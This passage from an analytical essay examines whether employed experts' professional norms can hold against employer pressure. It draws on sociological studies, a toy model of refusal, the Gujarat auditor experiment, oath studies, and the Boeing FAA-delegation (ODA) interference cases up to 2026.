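Brint traces the older ideal to doctors, lawyers and clergy in Britain and America, who dealt with life, liberty and salvation and depended on their clients' trust. When large organizations began to hire engineers, accountants and social workers in the 19th century, writers such as the British historian R. H. Tawney extended the ideal to people on salaries. For Tawney, the point of a profession was that its members "make health, or safety, or knowledge", not that they make money. Brint calls this ideal "social trustee professionalism". Skeptics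 have long seen such talk as cover for a monopoly that serves the profession's members. Freidson answered that a discipline can't survive without some protection from competition.

To track the ideal, Brint and Charles Levy studied speeches that leaders of ten professional associations gave between 1875 and 1995, and inaugural speeches by presidents of four colleges and universities. They coded each speech for more than a dozen kinds of concern. Until the Great Depression, the most common theme was what the profession contributed to civilization, such as justice for lawyers or beauty in buildings for architects. By 1970–1995, social and cultural themes of all kinds made up only about a quarter of the total, and speakers gave more time to membership and internal business. In the mid-1970s, one president of the American Bar Association used his speech to describe the formation of 15 commissions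 and projects.

Brint thinks "expert professionalism" replaced the older ideal. These professionals use advanced skill and judgment to further their organization's interests and their own careers. Brint's model is Robert McNamara, who brought financial analysis to the Ford Motor Company before he became US secretary of defense. Such an expert might produce an excellent estimate of how often the heater valve sticks, then leave the decision to whoever is paying.

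He gives several reasons for the change. Engineers, accountants and investment bankers, whose numbers were growing fast, saw nothing wrong with business and felt no need for an ideology that set them apart from it. Governments and corporations also took over more of the regulation of professions, often on behalf of consumers who thought they were paying too much. When a health insurer tries to hold down a doctor's fees, the doctor has a harder time posing as the patient's only defender.

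Speeches show what leaders wanted to say in public, so a decline in grand language doesn't prove that practitioners behaved worse. Mechanical engineers fit a simple story of decline especially poorly, because they never fully adopted the trustee ideal. Presidents of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers showed little interest in civilization at the start of the period, and the theme surged only temporarily, between 1930 and 1970.

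Freidson's ideology also requires less of professionals than Tawney's. An engineer who has no opinions about civilization but can't stand a badly run test has a reason to refuse to sign a false report. But the same engineer might be willing to sign an accurate report that the company will then suppress. Freidson's larger hope, that professionals would take responsibility for how others use their knowledge, depends on something closer to trusteeship. Brint finds that trusteeship persists in school teaching, public law and parts of general medicine, but is uncommon in work that is quantitative, well paid and done for profit-making corporations. Many technical jobs at AI companies fit that description.

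Brint doubts that better moral education will revive the old ideal. He has more sympathy for Adler's proposal to place responsibility with the whole team that treats a patient, including nurses and administrators, instead of with the individual doctor. But he thinks even a good team can't manage everything that practice in a large organization requires, so organizations also need dedicated units to make up for what individuals and teams overlook. Noordegraaf similarly writes that quality "is secured in processes, and not by persons".

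This makes a lot of sense, since a company that relies on one conscientious engineer is in trouble when that engineer is away. But in a company, a manager usually designs the process, staffs the unit and decides what happens to its findings. If responsibility belongs to the process, it may also be unclear whose job it is to refuse.

### Professional norms in English health care

Much of this debate is theoretical, but Martin, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) studied attempts to use professionalism in practice. *Professionalism redundant, reshaped, or reinvigorated?* is their ethnographic study of three projects to improve health care in England, a method in which researchers closely follow people in their everyday setting. They wanted to know how far an appeal to professionalism could engage clinicians in improving the quality of a service where markets and managers already had great influence.

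Practitioners strongly supported the idea, but the projects had trouble turning that support into motivation to change how people worked. Some of the tactics the projects used departed sharply from the traditional model, in which colleagues regulate each other's conduct. The researchers also found divisions between professional groups, so there was no single community whose approval everyone wanted. They concluded that professionalism has to work "creatively but carefully" with the market and managerial logics.

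A related case turned out better. *An ethnographic study of improving data collection and completeness* describes two national clinical audits that relied on medical centers submitting data about their work. Submissions and data quality improved before participation became mandatory. The study attributes this largely to respected leaders within the professions, who presented the audits as belonging to the professions rather than as an intrusion. But policymakers were also working in the background to improve data collection, and clinicians could see what had happened in neighboring specialties, so it is hard to tell how well the leaders would have done without that pressure.

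Doctors are a favorable case for professional control because they have licenses, long shared training and high status. If appeals to professionalism were often not enough to change their routines, such appeals would probably have less effect in an occupation without these advantages. But the projects asked clinicians to take on new work, which requires time and effort. A safety judgment may only require an expert to refuse to sign, which is less work but can take much more courage. Neither study tested such refusals.

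### One force among three

Professionalism is mixed with markets and management even in medicine, so the name "third logic" is misleading if it suggests a separate system. But an occupation's standards can still be a distinct force within an organization, because they come from outside the employer and can conflict with both market prices and managers' instructions. The critics disagree about how strong this force is and what form it now takes, but their accounts still depend on it.

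So the balance of control can differ from one decision to the next for employed experts. The heater engineer may have full control over how to run a valve trial, some influence over how many trials to run, and none over whether a bad result can delay a shipment. The engineer might still honestly report high autonomy at work in a staff survey.

It also means that experts can gain independence without keeping markets and managers out, which an employee couldn't do anyway. A chief executive can require the engineer's signature before any heater ships. An insurer can refuse to cover heaters without that signature, and shops can refuse to stock them. Authority and money then support the professional standard.

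This support lasts only as long as the interests behind it. The chief executive can suspend the rule in a bad December, and the insurer cares mainly about the fires it would have to pay for. If the rule is dropped and nobody outside the company notices, the engineer still knows what a competent colleague would refuse to sign, but the head of product writes the engineer's performance review.

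## Why would an employee's professional norm hold against an employer?

The heater engineer's employer controls the engineer's pay, promotions and references, so the engineer might give in. For a professional norm to hold, the engineer needs strong enough reasons to refuse. These may include conscience, the opinion of other engineers and the fear of losing a license. How strong they need to be depends on how much the engineer has to lose by refusing, which is less for someone who can easily find another job or who has legal protection.

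### Conscience and outside peers

Conscience guides people even when nobody is watching. Glaser (1963), who studied 332 scientists at a government medical research organization, describes how it can develop. Colleagues keep reminding scientists that their job is to advance knowledge, until the scientists adopt that goal as their own. Those who cared most about the goal were 19 percentage points more likely than the others to do research that colleagues rated highly. But their employer wanted the same research, so the survey doesn't show whether the scientists would have kept the goal if ordered to drop it.

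An expert's standards can also fade. An engineer who spends ten years surrounded by salespeople may come to see a valve that sticks once in a hundred times as normal. This is less likely if the engineer has an outside reference group, meaning peers beyond the employer whose approval, standards and sanctions matter to the engineer's career. If the engineer sits on a committee that writes gas-safety standards, the other members will recognize the danger of a sticking valve, and one of them may be a future employer.

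In 1957 the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner applied a similar idea to employees. "Cosmopolitans" look to their profession for approval and a career, while "locals" look to their employer. Gouldner saw a tension between an organization's need for loyalty, which locals serve, and its need for expertise, which cosmopolitans serve. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson defined professionals in government agencies as employees who get a significant part of their rewards from organized fellow practitioners outside the agency. By that definition, people with impressive degrees aren't professionals if only their boss's opinion affects them.

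Hyman (1960) warned that researchers have to find out which groups a person looks to rather than assuming they know. Membership in an engineering society is therefore weak evidence that the heater engineer looks to it. We would learn more from knowing whether the engineer would be embarrassed to describe the valve trials at the society's annual meeting.

Cosmopolitans may quit rather than refuse. According to Glaser, they have little loyalty to their employer and keep looking for better positions, so they leave often. An engineer who quits in November over the valve avoids signing anything false, but the company may still ship the heaters if a local takes over the job.

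Loyalty to an employer doesn't rule out loyalty to a profession. Glaser found that the most motivated scientists also worked longest on the organization's other business, and argued that one person can be both cosmopolitan and local when the employer's goals match the profession's. Patterson, in *Cosmopolitan-Local*, similarly treats the two as independent dimensions rather than opposites. The heater engineer is probably both for most of the year, since the company also wants safe heaters. We could therefore infer little from years of good relations with the head of product about what happens when making a heater safe means missing a season.

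Outside peers also have to value the conduct that the norm requires. In Glaser's organization, promotion depended partly on a scientist's reputation in the field, but scientists earned that reputation through research and would have gained little of it by refusing to sign something. Some occupational cultures may even make people behave worse. City AM's *Are bankers dishonest?* reports that economists at the University of Zurich tested 128 employees of a large international bank and found them more likely to lie when they were thinking about their jobs.

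A licensed engineer who breaks the norm risks a financial penalty as well as social ones. Losing the license could hurt more than losing a job, because it may shut the engineer out of every company in the industry. But the threat is weak if the licensing board rarely investigates anyone. Refusing an employer is less risky for an engineer whom a competitor would hire within a month. Legal protection, such as the EU's ban on dismissing data protection officers for doing their job, makes punishment by the employer less likely.

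### A simple model of an objection

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an engineer thinks that signing would be wrong and compares the personal cost of signing with the personal cost of refusing. The engineer objects when

qV + M > pL(1 − r)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the license | 2,000 |
| q | Chance of losing it for a wrong sign-off | 0.05 |
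| M | Weight of conscience | 20 |
| L | Loss if the employer punishes the objection | 400 |
| p | Chance of punishment | 0.5 |
| r | Share of the loss recovered in another job | 0.25 |

Suppose the license is worth $2 million over a career, and the engineer would give up $20,000 to avoid signing something wrong. In thousands of dollars, the cost of signing is 0.05 × 2,000 + 20 = 120, and the cost of refusing is 0.5 × 400 × 0.75 = 150, so the engineer signs. If a new law cuts the chance of punishment from 0.5 to 0.2, the cost of refusing falls to 60, and the engineer refuses without any change in conscience.

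Whether the norm holds depends on how likely the engineer thinks punishment is. A legal protection that nobody at the company has heard of would therefore have no effect, and surveys of whether employees feel pressure, such as Boeing's, are useful evidence.

Even if the chance of punishment stays at 0.5, the engineer objects once q rises above 0.065, r above 0.4, or M above 50. Getting a licensing board to act slightly more often is probably easier than making engineers two and a half times as conscientious.

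An engineer without a license has only conscience as a reason to object, and so signs even when the chance of being punished for objecting is 0.2 (conscience counts for 20, the expected punishment for 60). That chance would have to fall below about 0.07 before the engineer objected. Most American professionals have no license, so a modest legal protection may not be enough for them.

The model oversimplifies conscience, since some people wouldn't sign at any price. It also combines several motives into one variable, M. *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023) distinguishes three reasons not to break an oath, apart from money: thinking less of oneself, looking bad to the other party, and looking bad to an audience. If the company files the engineer's report where nobody will read it, only the concern for self-image is likely to remain.

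The formula includes no penalty for a needless refusal. An engineer who is unsure about a heater and could lose a license worth $2 million by signing has good reason to refuse, even if the heater is probably fine. A severe licensing board could therefore make engineers too cautious.

### Finding someone else to sign

If an engineer refuses to sign, the head of product can ask another. Suppose the company can ask k engineers, and each refuses independently with probability s. They all refuse with probability s^k, so the company finds one who will sign with probability 1 − s^k. If s is 0.9 and k is 10, that probability is about 65%, so the heaters would probably ship even though each engineer is 90% likely to refuse.

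Engineers who are more conscientious help, but less so when the company has more of them to ask. If each refuses with probability 0.99, the company's chance of finding one who will sign falls to about 10% with ten engineers, but is back up to 63% with a hundred. The formula also assumes that the company asks engineers at random, when a real company would start with the one known for signing.

Engineers also have less reason to refuse to sign if they expect a colleague to sign instead, because they may lose their jobs without making any household safer. A license gives them a reason to refuse anyway, since signing puts their own license at risk whether or not a colleague would have signed.

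All of this applies only to a reserved decision, which is valid only if someone with a specified qualification makes or signs it. If no rule requires an engineer's signature, the company doesn't have to look for a second engineer.

Shared standards help because they stop the refusals from being independent. Suppose all ten engineers apply the same written rule, that no heater may ship if its valve sticks more than once in a thousand trials. A valve that fails the rule for one engineer fails it for the rest, so the company gains nothing by asking another engineer. In the extreme case, where the experts always agree, a 90% chance of refusal leaves the company a 10% chance of finding a signer, however many experts it asks. The drawback is that a bad rule will make all ten engineers wrong at once.

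The other remedy is a rule against asking one engineer after another until someone signs, which reduces k. The rule could require the company to record each refusal and show it to the next engineer, who would have to explain any disagreement in writing. A stricter version would take the choice of expert away from the company. Banning second opinions outright would probably be a mistake, because the first engineer may have been overcautious.

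### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a rule of this kind in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors had several features of a profession: audit team members needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years and could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

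These safeguards largely failed. When independent engineers repeated the measurements at plants under the usual system, they found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors also placed a suspicious 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%.

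Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. In terms of the model, they could lose their certificates, but this was unlikely because the regulator reviewed most reports only as a formality. Because plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business.

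The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

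The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so it's harder to say which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they did not randomize that change separately. Some false reporting also continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of the treated plants as just below the limit for suspended particles, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

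### Reminders of a professional oath

Unlike the Gujarat experiment, which changed only the auditors' incentives, two other experiments reminded people of a norm without changing their incentives.

Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone working in the financial sector to take an oath that includes a promise to make the customer's interests central. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each shopper wanted to buy an €8,000 car and had €12,000 in savings, enough to pay for it and keep a sensible reserve. A loan would therefore have benefited the bank more than the customer.

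Without a reminder, 46.3% of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than using the savings. When shoppers mentioned the oath and asked about its purpose, this fell to 29.9%. On other visits, shoppers instead complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients, then asked how this one protected its clients' interests. The figure was then 35.8%, but the difference from no reminder was not statistically significant.

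All the advisers had already taken the oath, so the experiment tested only the effect of reminding them of it. The reminder made advisers more neutral but not much more favorable to the customer. The share who favored neither option rose from 4.5% to 17.9%, while the average strength of the advice barely changed. Dutch policy experts had predicted a larger effect.

It is also unclear whether the reminder worked through conscience. A customer who brings up the oath might seem more likely to file a complaint, and 30% of the financial professionals Weitzel and Kirchler surveyed thought this was the best explanation. The actual risk of discipline was tiny. Between 2016 and 2019, the body that enforces the oath ruled in 3 to 24 cases a year, among about 87,000 bank employees. If the heater engineer's chance of losing a $2 million license were 24 in 87,000, the expected loss would be only about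 $550. The risk per broken oath is presumably higher, since not every banker breaks the oath every year, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to matter much in the model.

In the second experiment, Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter had 132 medical students at two universities in Munich play twelve games with small sums of money (*Professional norms and physician behavior*, 2014; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2015). Before the games, 37 of the students saw a modern version of the Hippocratic Oath in a survey question. In four of the games, students could give up some of their own money to benefit another student or a charity. Those who had seen the oath gave 48% of the maximum on average, while the rest gave 33%.

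In the other eight games, the money came from three bystanders. Students who had seen the oath were about 25% more generous in these games too. The difference was statistically significant in only five of them, and in all five the students also earned more by giving more.

This result makes sense because the oath concerns patients and doesn't mention the people who pay for treatment. It suggests that the wording of a professional code matters. If the heater engineer's code mentions only clients, it may do little to protect the neighbor whose house would also burn. The oath's effect seemed weaker in the last few games, and the researchers suspected that the reminder was wearing off, although a typical session took only 15 minutes.

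Both studies suggest that professional norms can change behavior when someone has just brought them up, and the Dutch study found this among people doing their ordinary jobs. But the students earned about €6 each, the bankers risked losing at most the sale of a small loan, and no participant's manager had ordered them to act against these norms.

### Rare disasters

In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor's reading by returning to the same plant, typically about ten days later. Nobody can check a small probability of disaster this way. Suppose an expert approves a chemical plant that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding this year, although the profession's standard allows at most 1 in a million. In 999 cases out of 1,000, nothing happens and the approval looks fine.

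In the model, if a licensing board acts only after accidents, the chance of losing the license for that approval is at most 0.001, which reduces the expected loss from 100 to at most 2. Adding 20 for conscience brings the expected loss from signing to at most 22. The expert would still lose 60 by refusing under the law that changed the heater engineer's mind, so this expert signs.

If an expert refuses to approve a plant, the employer can point to the revenue lost by not opening it, but the expert can't show that it would have exploded. A company that promotes people on their record may therefore gradually and unintentionally fill its senior posts with people who tend to approve plants. Bonuses for accuracy could make this worse, because an expert who calls everything safe will be right almost every year.

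The best alternative is probably for peers to judge the reasoning behind a signature without waiting for an accident. They can repeat the tests, look for near misses that the report left out, and ask whether a competent colleague would have signed on the same evidence. A licensing board that did this could punish a careless approval even if the plant never exploded. But the peers would need to agree on what counts as good evidence, which is much easier for gas valves than for a new technology.

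The Gujarat plants also lost the power to choose their auditors and set the auditors' fees, and that part of the reform doesn't require the danger to be measurable. It is hard to copy inside a company, because the employer chooses the engineer and pays the engineer's salary.

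## What happened when Boeing's employees certified aircraft for the regulator?

Boeing hires and pays over 1,000 people who act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, when they approve a design or inspect a finished plane. Their signatures can count as the US government's. Their position is much like the heater engineer's, except that a federal agency is supposed to support them. A fair amount of evidence now exists on how much this helps.

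### How the delegation works

American law has let the government delegate aviation safety work since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA expanded a form of delegation called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a company with the right skills and record make findings and issue certificates on the agency's behalf. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the 2024 report of a panel that Congress ordered, calls the company the "holder" of the authorization and the employees who do the FAA's work its "unit".

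Boeing's unit members approve designs, witness tests, and check whether parts and aircraft match the approved design. They can also issue airworthiness certificates when the FAA allows it. This certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and Boeing can't deliver a plane without one. These are all reserved decisions. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that companies with an ODA have routinely done more than 90% of the certification work on large aircraft for decades.

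A unit member is legally distinct from Boeing while performing one of these functions and must act independently of it. But a Boeing supervisor still influences the member's pay, career and annual assessment. A member with a concern can raise it with the ODA administrators, who run the unit and also work for Boeing, or directly with the FAA team that oversees the company.

The FAA gets expertise in return. Gates, in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*, describes the engineers in the unit as typically very experienced specialists, and few outsiders could know a Boeing plane as well. In Freidson's terms, ODA follows professional control in letting only qualified experts make certain decisions, but managers still control the experts' careers. ODA therefore needs shielding, which means arrangements that stop an employer from overruling, buying or punishing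 an expert's judgment for commercial or managerial reasons.

### Pressure around the 737 MAX and the 787

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Gates, Boeing's engineers had failed to flag fatal flaws in their safety assessments, and the company had largely hidden technical details about flight control changes that FAA engineers should have seen. In later surveys, unit members often said they felt pressure to approve tests or ignore potential problems. Aviation Week adds that those who wanted to speak up often saw no clear way to reach someone sympathetic at the FAA.

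The pressure may not have caused the crashes. A unit member who isn't told how a system has changed may sign in good faith, and a ban on retaliation would make no difference, because shielding experts from pressure only helps those who have an objection.

Events at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina are closer to the heater case. *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees* (Werfelman, 2020) reports that the FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties over these events. The FAA alleged that for about 20 months, ending in July 2019, members of two units had answered to managers outside the approved ODA structure. It also alleged that Boeing had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019, and again during the inspection of a 787-9 in February 2020. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure at the plant.

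The pressure led to a penalty, but the FAA said the unit had still done its job properly and made sure that aircraft were safe before issuing their certificates.

### What changed after the crashes

FAA rules already required an ODA holder to ensure that neither conflicting duties nor "other interference" affected unit members' work for the agency (14 CFR 183.57(c)). In 2020 Congress went further with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added a section on interference to federal law (49 U.S.C. 44742).

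The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) defines interference under the statute to include anything a reasonable person would conclude was meant to influence a unit member's work for the FAA. Giving a member other duties that conflict with that work also counts, whatever the intention. So does reprisal, such as changing a member's pay, duties, work location or job security because the member reported interference or considered reporting it. At companies that make large airplanes, a supervisor who interferes can personally face a civil penalty.

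The statute's wording fits the problem well, because a manager can usually punish an engineer without firing anyone, and the wording covers those quieter methods. In the earlier model, the statute should lower the chance that an objection is punished, provided that members believe it works.

The FAA turned the ban into procedures through a series of one-year notices, beginning in September 2022. Under the 2024 version, a company had to do the following:

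- ask every unit member once a year, anonymously, about unreported interference
- tell the FAA about an allegation within two business days
- finish its own investigation within 30 days, unless the FAA granted an extension
- send the FAA the results within another 15 days
- let members contact the FAA without restriction.

The company investigated first, and an ODA administrator was responsible for deciding whether colleagues had interfered with a member of the unit. FAA staff then reviewed the company's conclusion, working largely from the evidence in its report, and could suspend or end the company's authorization.

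Both Boeing and the FAA were slow to handle allegations of undue pressure. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG, 2024) reviewed 34 allegations that Boeing had reported. The FAA had closed only 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, although its own procedure allowed 75. It had been reviewing the other 20 for more than 454 days on average. Boeing added to the delays by repeatedly leaving out details that the FAA needed. It had also taken almost six months per case to notify the agency, until new procedures in June 2023 cut the time to seven days or less.

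An engineer who reported pressure could therefore easily go through an annual performance review, and perhaps a round of layoffs, before the FAA decided whether anyone had done anything wrong.

In 2021 Boeing also separated the administration of the ODA from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for unit members to consult. It grouped the members with the most certification work under supervisors with regulatory experience. The FAA assigned each member a contact at the agency. These changes partly separated members from the managers responsible for delivering planes, but everyone involved except the FAA contacts still worked for Boeing.

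### Did unit members feel safer?

Boeing and the FAA both asked unit members about pressure, but they asked different questions.

| | Boeing, 2019 | FAA, 2021 | Boeing, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Boeing | FAA | Integrity Lab, for Boeing |
| Number asked | About 1,000 | Unclear | About 1,000 |
| Response rate | 60% | Unclear | 71% |
| Reported pressure or interference | 44% or 40% | Not comparable | 14% |
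| Feared retaliation | 37% | Not comparable | 24% |
| Raised concerns about independence | Not comparable | 35% | Not comparable |

The two figures for 2019 come from different accounts of the survey. Gates reports 44% for "undue pressure", while Aviation Week reports 40.1% for interference.

Levin reports in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35% of the employees surveyed raised issues of conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. The figure comes from a letter that the FAA's Boeing oversight office sent the company in August 2021. One employee said that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing". It isn't clear how many people the FAA interviewed or how representative they were, so we can't tell from the 35% whether things had improved since 2019.

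Boeing's own surveys are easier to compare, and they appear to show a large improvement. In 2022, 49% of respondents said interference was becoming less of a problem, while 6% said it was getting worse. But Boeing had brought in an outside firm, Integrity Lab, which worked with the FAA on new questions. Some of the apparent improvement could come from the new wording, or from employees answering an outsider differently.

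People who didn't respond could also change the results. If none of them feared retaliation, about 22% of everyone Boeing asked feared it in 2019 and 17% in 2022. If all of them did, the shares were about 62% and 46%. Those extremes are implausible, and fear probably did decline, since several answers moved in the same direction and more people responded. But the ranges overlap too much for the surveys to prove it.

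Eugene Soltes, the Harvard Business School professor who founded Integrity Lab, said that around 20% of employees at any large multinational typically report such fear. He added that people who saw interference as a problem mostly cited past examples, which he took as a sign of "lingering doubt" that the culture had changed. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer who had worked with Boeing's unit members, called the result terrible and said nobody should fear retaliation.

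Dostert has the better argument, I think most readers would agree, because the comparison with an ordinary multinational sets the bar too low.

Most employees of a multinational don't make decisions on the government's behalf that passengers' lives depend on. The 24% also isn't the chance of punishment in the earlier model, since a quarter of members might think retaliation nearly certain while the rest think it negligible. Safety depends on how many members fear retaliation enough to sign against their own judgment, and none of these surveys measured that.

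### Pay and layoffs

The FAA's expert panel conducted the most thorough review of the reorganized unit, from March 2023 to February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analyzed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with FAA staff and Boeing employees, who ranged from line workers to a board member. Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some employees said company lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel also signed confidentiality agreements that kept proprietary information out of its report, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

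The panel concluded that the reorganization had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but still left some, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking", and that these affected how well members could do their work for the FAA.

In its chapter on the ODA, the panel reported that the old chain of command was still in place. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their previous ones, although their reporting lines had changed "on paper". Boeing's written procedures still referred to the old structure. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career path was also one of the assessors in the annual audit of how well that engineer performed FAA functions. Some members who had raised concerns said that their leaders began to treat them differently, or that they received new assignments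 they hadn't asked for.

The panel established that managers had the means to retaliate, and it heard examples, but it didn't report how many employees had lost pay or rank this way. When it asked Boeing for measurements of whether the company's protections worked, Boeing provided none.

Layoffs make it especially easy to punish an engineer for holding up a plane. A manager can rank the engineer slightly lower without mentioning the plane, and when hundreds of people lose their jobs at once, it is hard to prove why one of them did. Executives had only a weak financial reason to protect objectors. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4% of their annual incentive award for 2022.

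The FAA didn't always support unit members either. Its employees told the panel that agency managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting them. In a separate survey, FAA safety staff reported pressure from industry. A unit member who resists a Boeing manager for months may therefore still be overruled by FAA managers, to whom the ban on interference by employers doesn't apply.

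The panel also found that unit members faced pressure from the FAA. Some FAA employees asked them for information about suppliers and quality control that was outside the members' delegated work. These requests could make colleagues see the members as informants, and some other employees were already hesitant to discuss compliance with them.

### Two engineers who won the argument

In April 2024, the engineers' union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), made public a case that shows how someone can win a safety dispute and still suffer for it. According to SPEEA (2024), two unit members insisted in 2022 that Boeing redo its analysis of the onboard computer networks on the 777 and 787 because new FAA guidance called for different assumptions. Managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. After nearly six months, the engineers prevailed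 with the FAA's backing, and Boeing redid the work.

Both engineers then received identical negative performance reviews, which Boeing uses to decide raises, promotions and who is at risk in a layoff. The union says their manager admitted to rating them poorly at the request of the 777 and 787 managers who had lost the dispute. Boeing refused to change the reviews. One engineer quit, and the other filed a formal complaint, which Boeing closed after concluding that the events did not meet the legal definition of interference or retaliation. The union then filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board to obtain the report Boeing had sent to the FAA about the case.

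This is only the union's account, and the union was in a dispute with Boeing at the time. It is also not fully independent of the expert panel's findings. Rich Plunkett, the union official who presented the case, had served on the panel, as the union federation IFPTE notes. But if the account is even roughly right, the managers used the very methods the panel was worried about, and Boeing's own investigators found nothing illegal in the managers' conduct.

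The FAA's support got the analysis redone, but it apparently didn't protect a performance review several months later, when the technical question was closed and the dispute looked like an ordinary personnel matter.

### Did the shield fail or work?

The FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing on September 12, 2025, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards.

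One could take this as proof that the law had failed to protect unit members. Roughly three years after Congress passed it, someone at Boeing still pressed a unit member over a delivery date. The penalty was also small, even though it covered hundreds of quality violations as well as the interference. By comparison, the inspector general put the losses from reworking 787s with nonconforming parts at over $5.8 billion. The penalty came more than a year and a half after the last violation.

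However, the member recognized the problem and reached the right conclusion under pressure, and the FAA found out and used its maximum penalty authority. No safeguard can stop every impatient colleague from applying pressure, so a case that ends in a fine may count as a success.

The case for success depends on the member having refused, and the FAA didn't say whether the member eventually signed. Even with the member's signature, a government inspector still had to approve the plane, because only FAA employees had been allowed to issue airworthiness certificates for 737s since November 2019.

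The Boeing cases suggest that the arrangement protects decisions better than it protects the people who make them. In South Carolina the inspections were sound despite the pressure, and in the network dispute Boeing redid the analysis but the engineers got bad reviews. Their treatment could also affect passengers' safety, because other engineers notice what happens to colleagues who object. The panel heard major concern that experienced people were leaving without being replaced. It didn't attribute this to retaliation, but a unit that loses its most stubborn members will be easier to pressure.

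Even this conclusion may be too favorable, because no case arises when a member quietly gives in. In the 2022 survey, 14% of about 710 respondents, or roughly 100 people, had encountered or perceived interference. The inspector general later had only 34 reported allegations to review. The periods and definitions differ, and several people may have had the same incident in mind, but the FAA probably never heard about much of the pressure. Boeing could also look among its unit members for someone more willing to sign, which is the replacement problem described earlier.

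Even final inspectors who are free to refuse a certificate can't see everything that happened earlier on the production line. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in midair, after workers at Boeing's factory had closed it without all its retention bolts. FAA employees were issuing every 737 certificate at the time, so the inspector who cleared that plane didn't work for Boeing.

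### The FAA hands the certificates back

FAA managers told the inspector general that unit members are most likely to face undue pressure at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last step before delivery. When Boeing's unit did these inspections, the company could present a plane at any time, which might leave the inspector too little time before the delivery date. After the FAA took over, it required Boeing to schedule inspections in advance. Advance scheduling is an easy and underrated way to shield inspectors, because it removes some of the pressure without requiring them to be brave.

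The agency was less careful about when to return the authority. Officials began the process in August 2023 but could not show the inspector general any criteria for it. Those who supported it didn't know that another FAA group had open investigations into undue pressure. One official described a steady improvement in quality, but the inspector general's analysis of the same 737 data found that the average number of problems per inspection rose by 0.091 a month, or nearly three over the whole period. The door plug accident happened before senior officials had approved the request.

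On September 26, 2025, two weeks after proposing the fine for interference, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) gave Boeing back responsibility for certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, because over eight months it had seen comparable production quality findings whether Boeing or the agency issued them.

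Alternating weeks was a sensible test, because if Boeing's inspectors had been much more lenient than the FAA's, they should have found fewer problems in planes from the same factories. But the two groups inspected different aircraft, whereas the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements at the same plants. Everyone at Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing results and could keep the authority, which gave managers a strong reason to leave unit members alone, though that reason is weaker now.

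In October 2025, the FAA made some protections more permanent by replacing the temporary notices with its *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures*. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*, the new procedures include the policy against interference and members' right to contact the FAA. They also provide for the FAA to approve unit members selected by companies with authority over aircraft designs, so Boeing no longer has an entirely free choice of who signs.

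The FAA now relies less on delegation for the riskiest design questions. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments and other novel or safety-critical areas.

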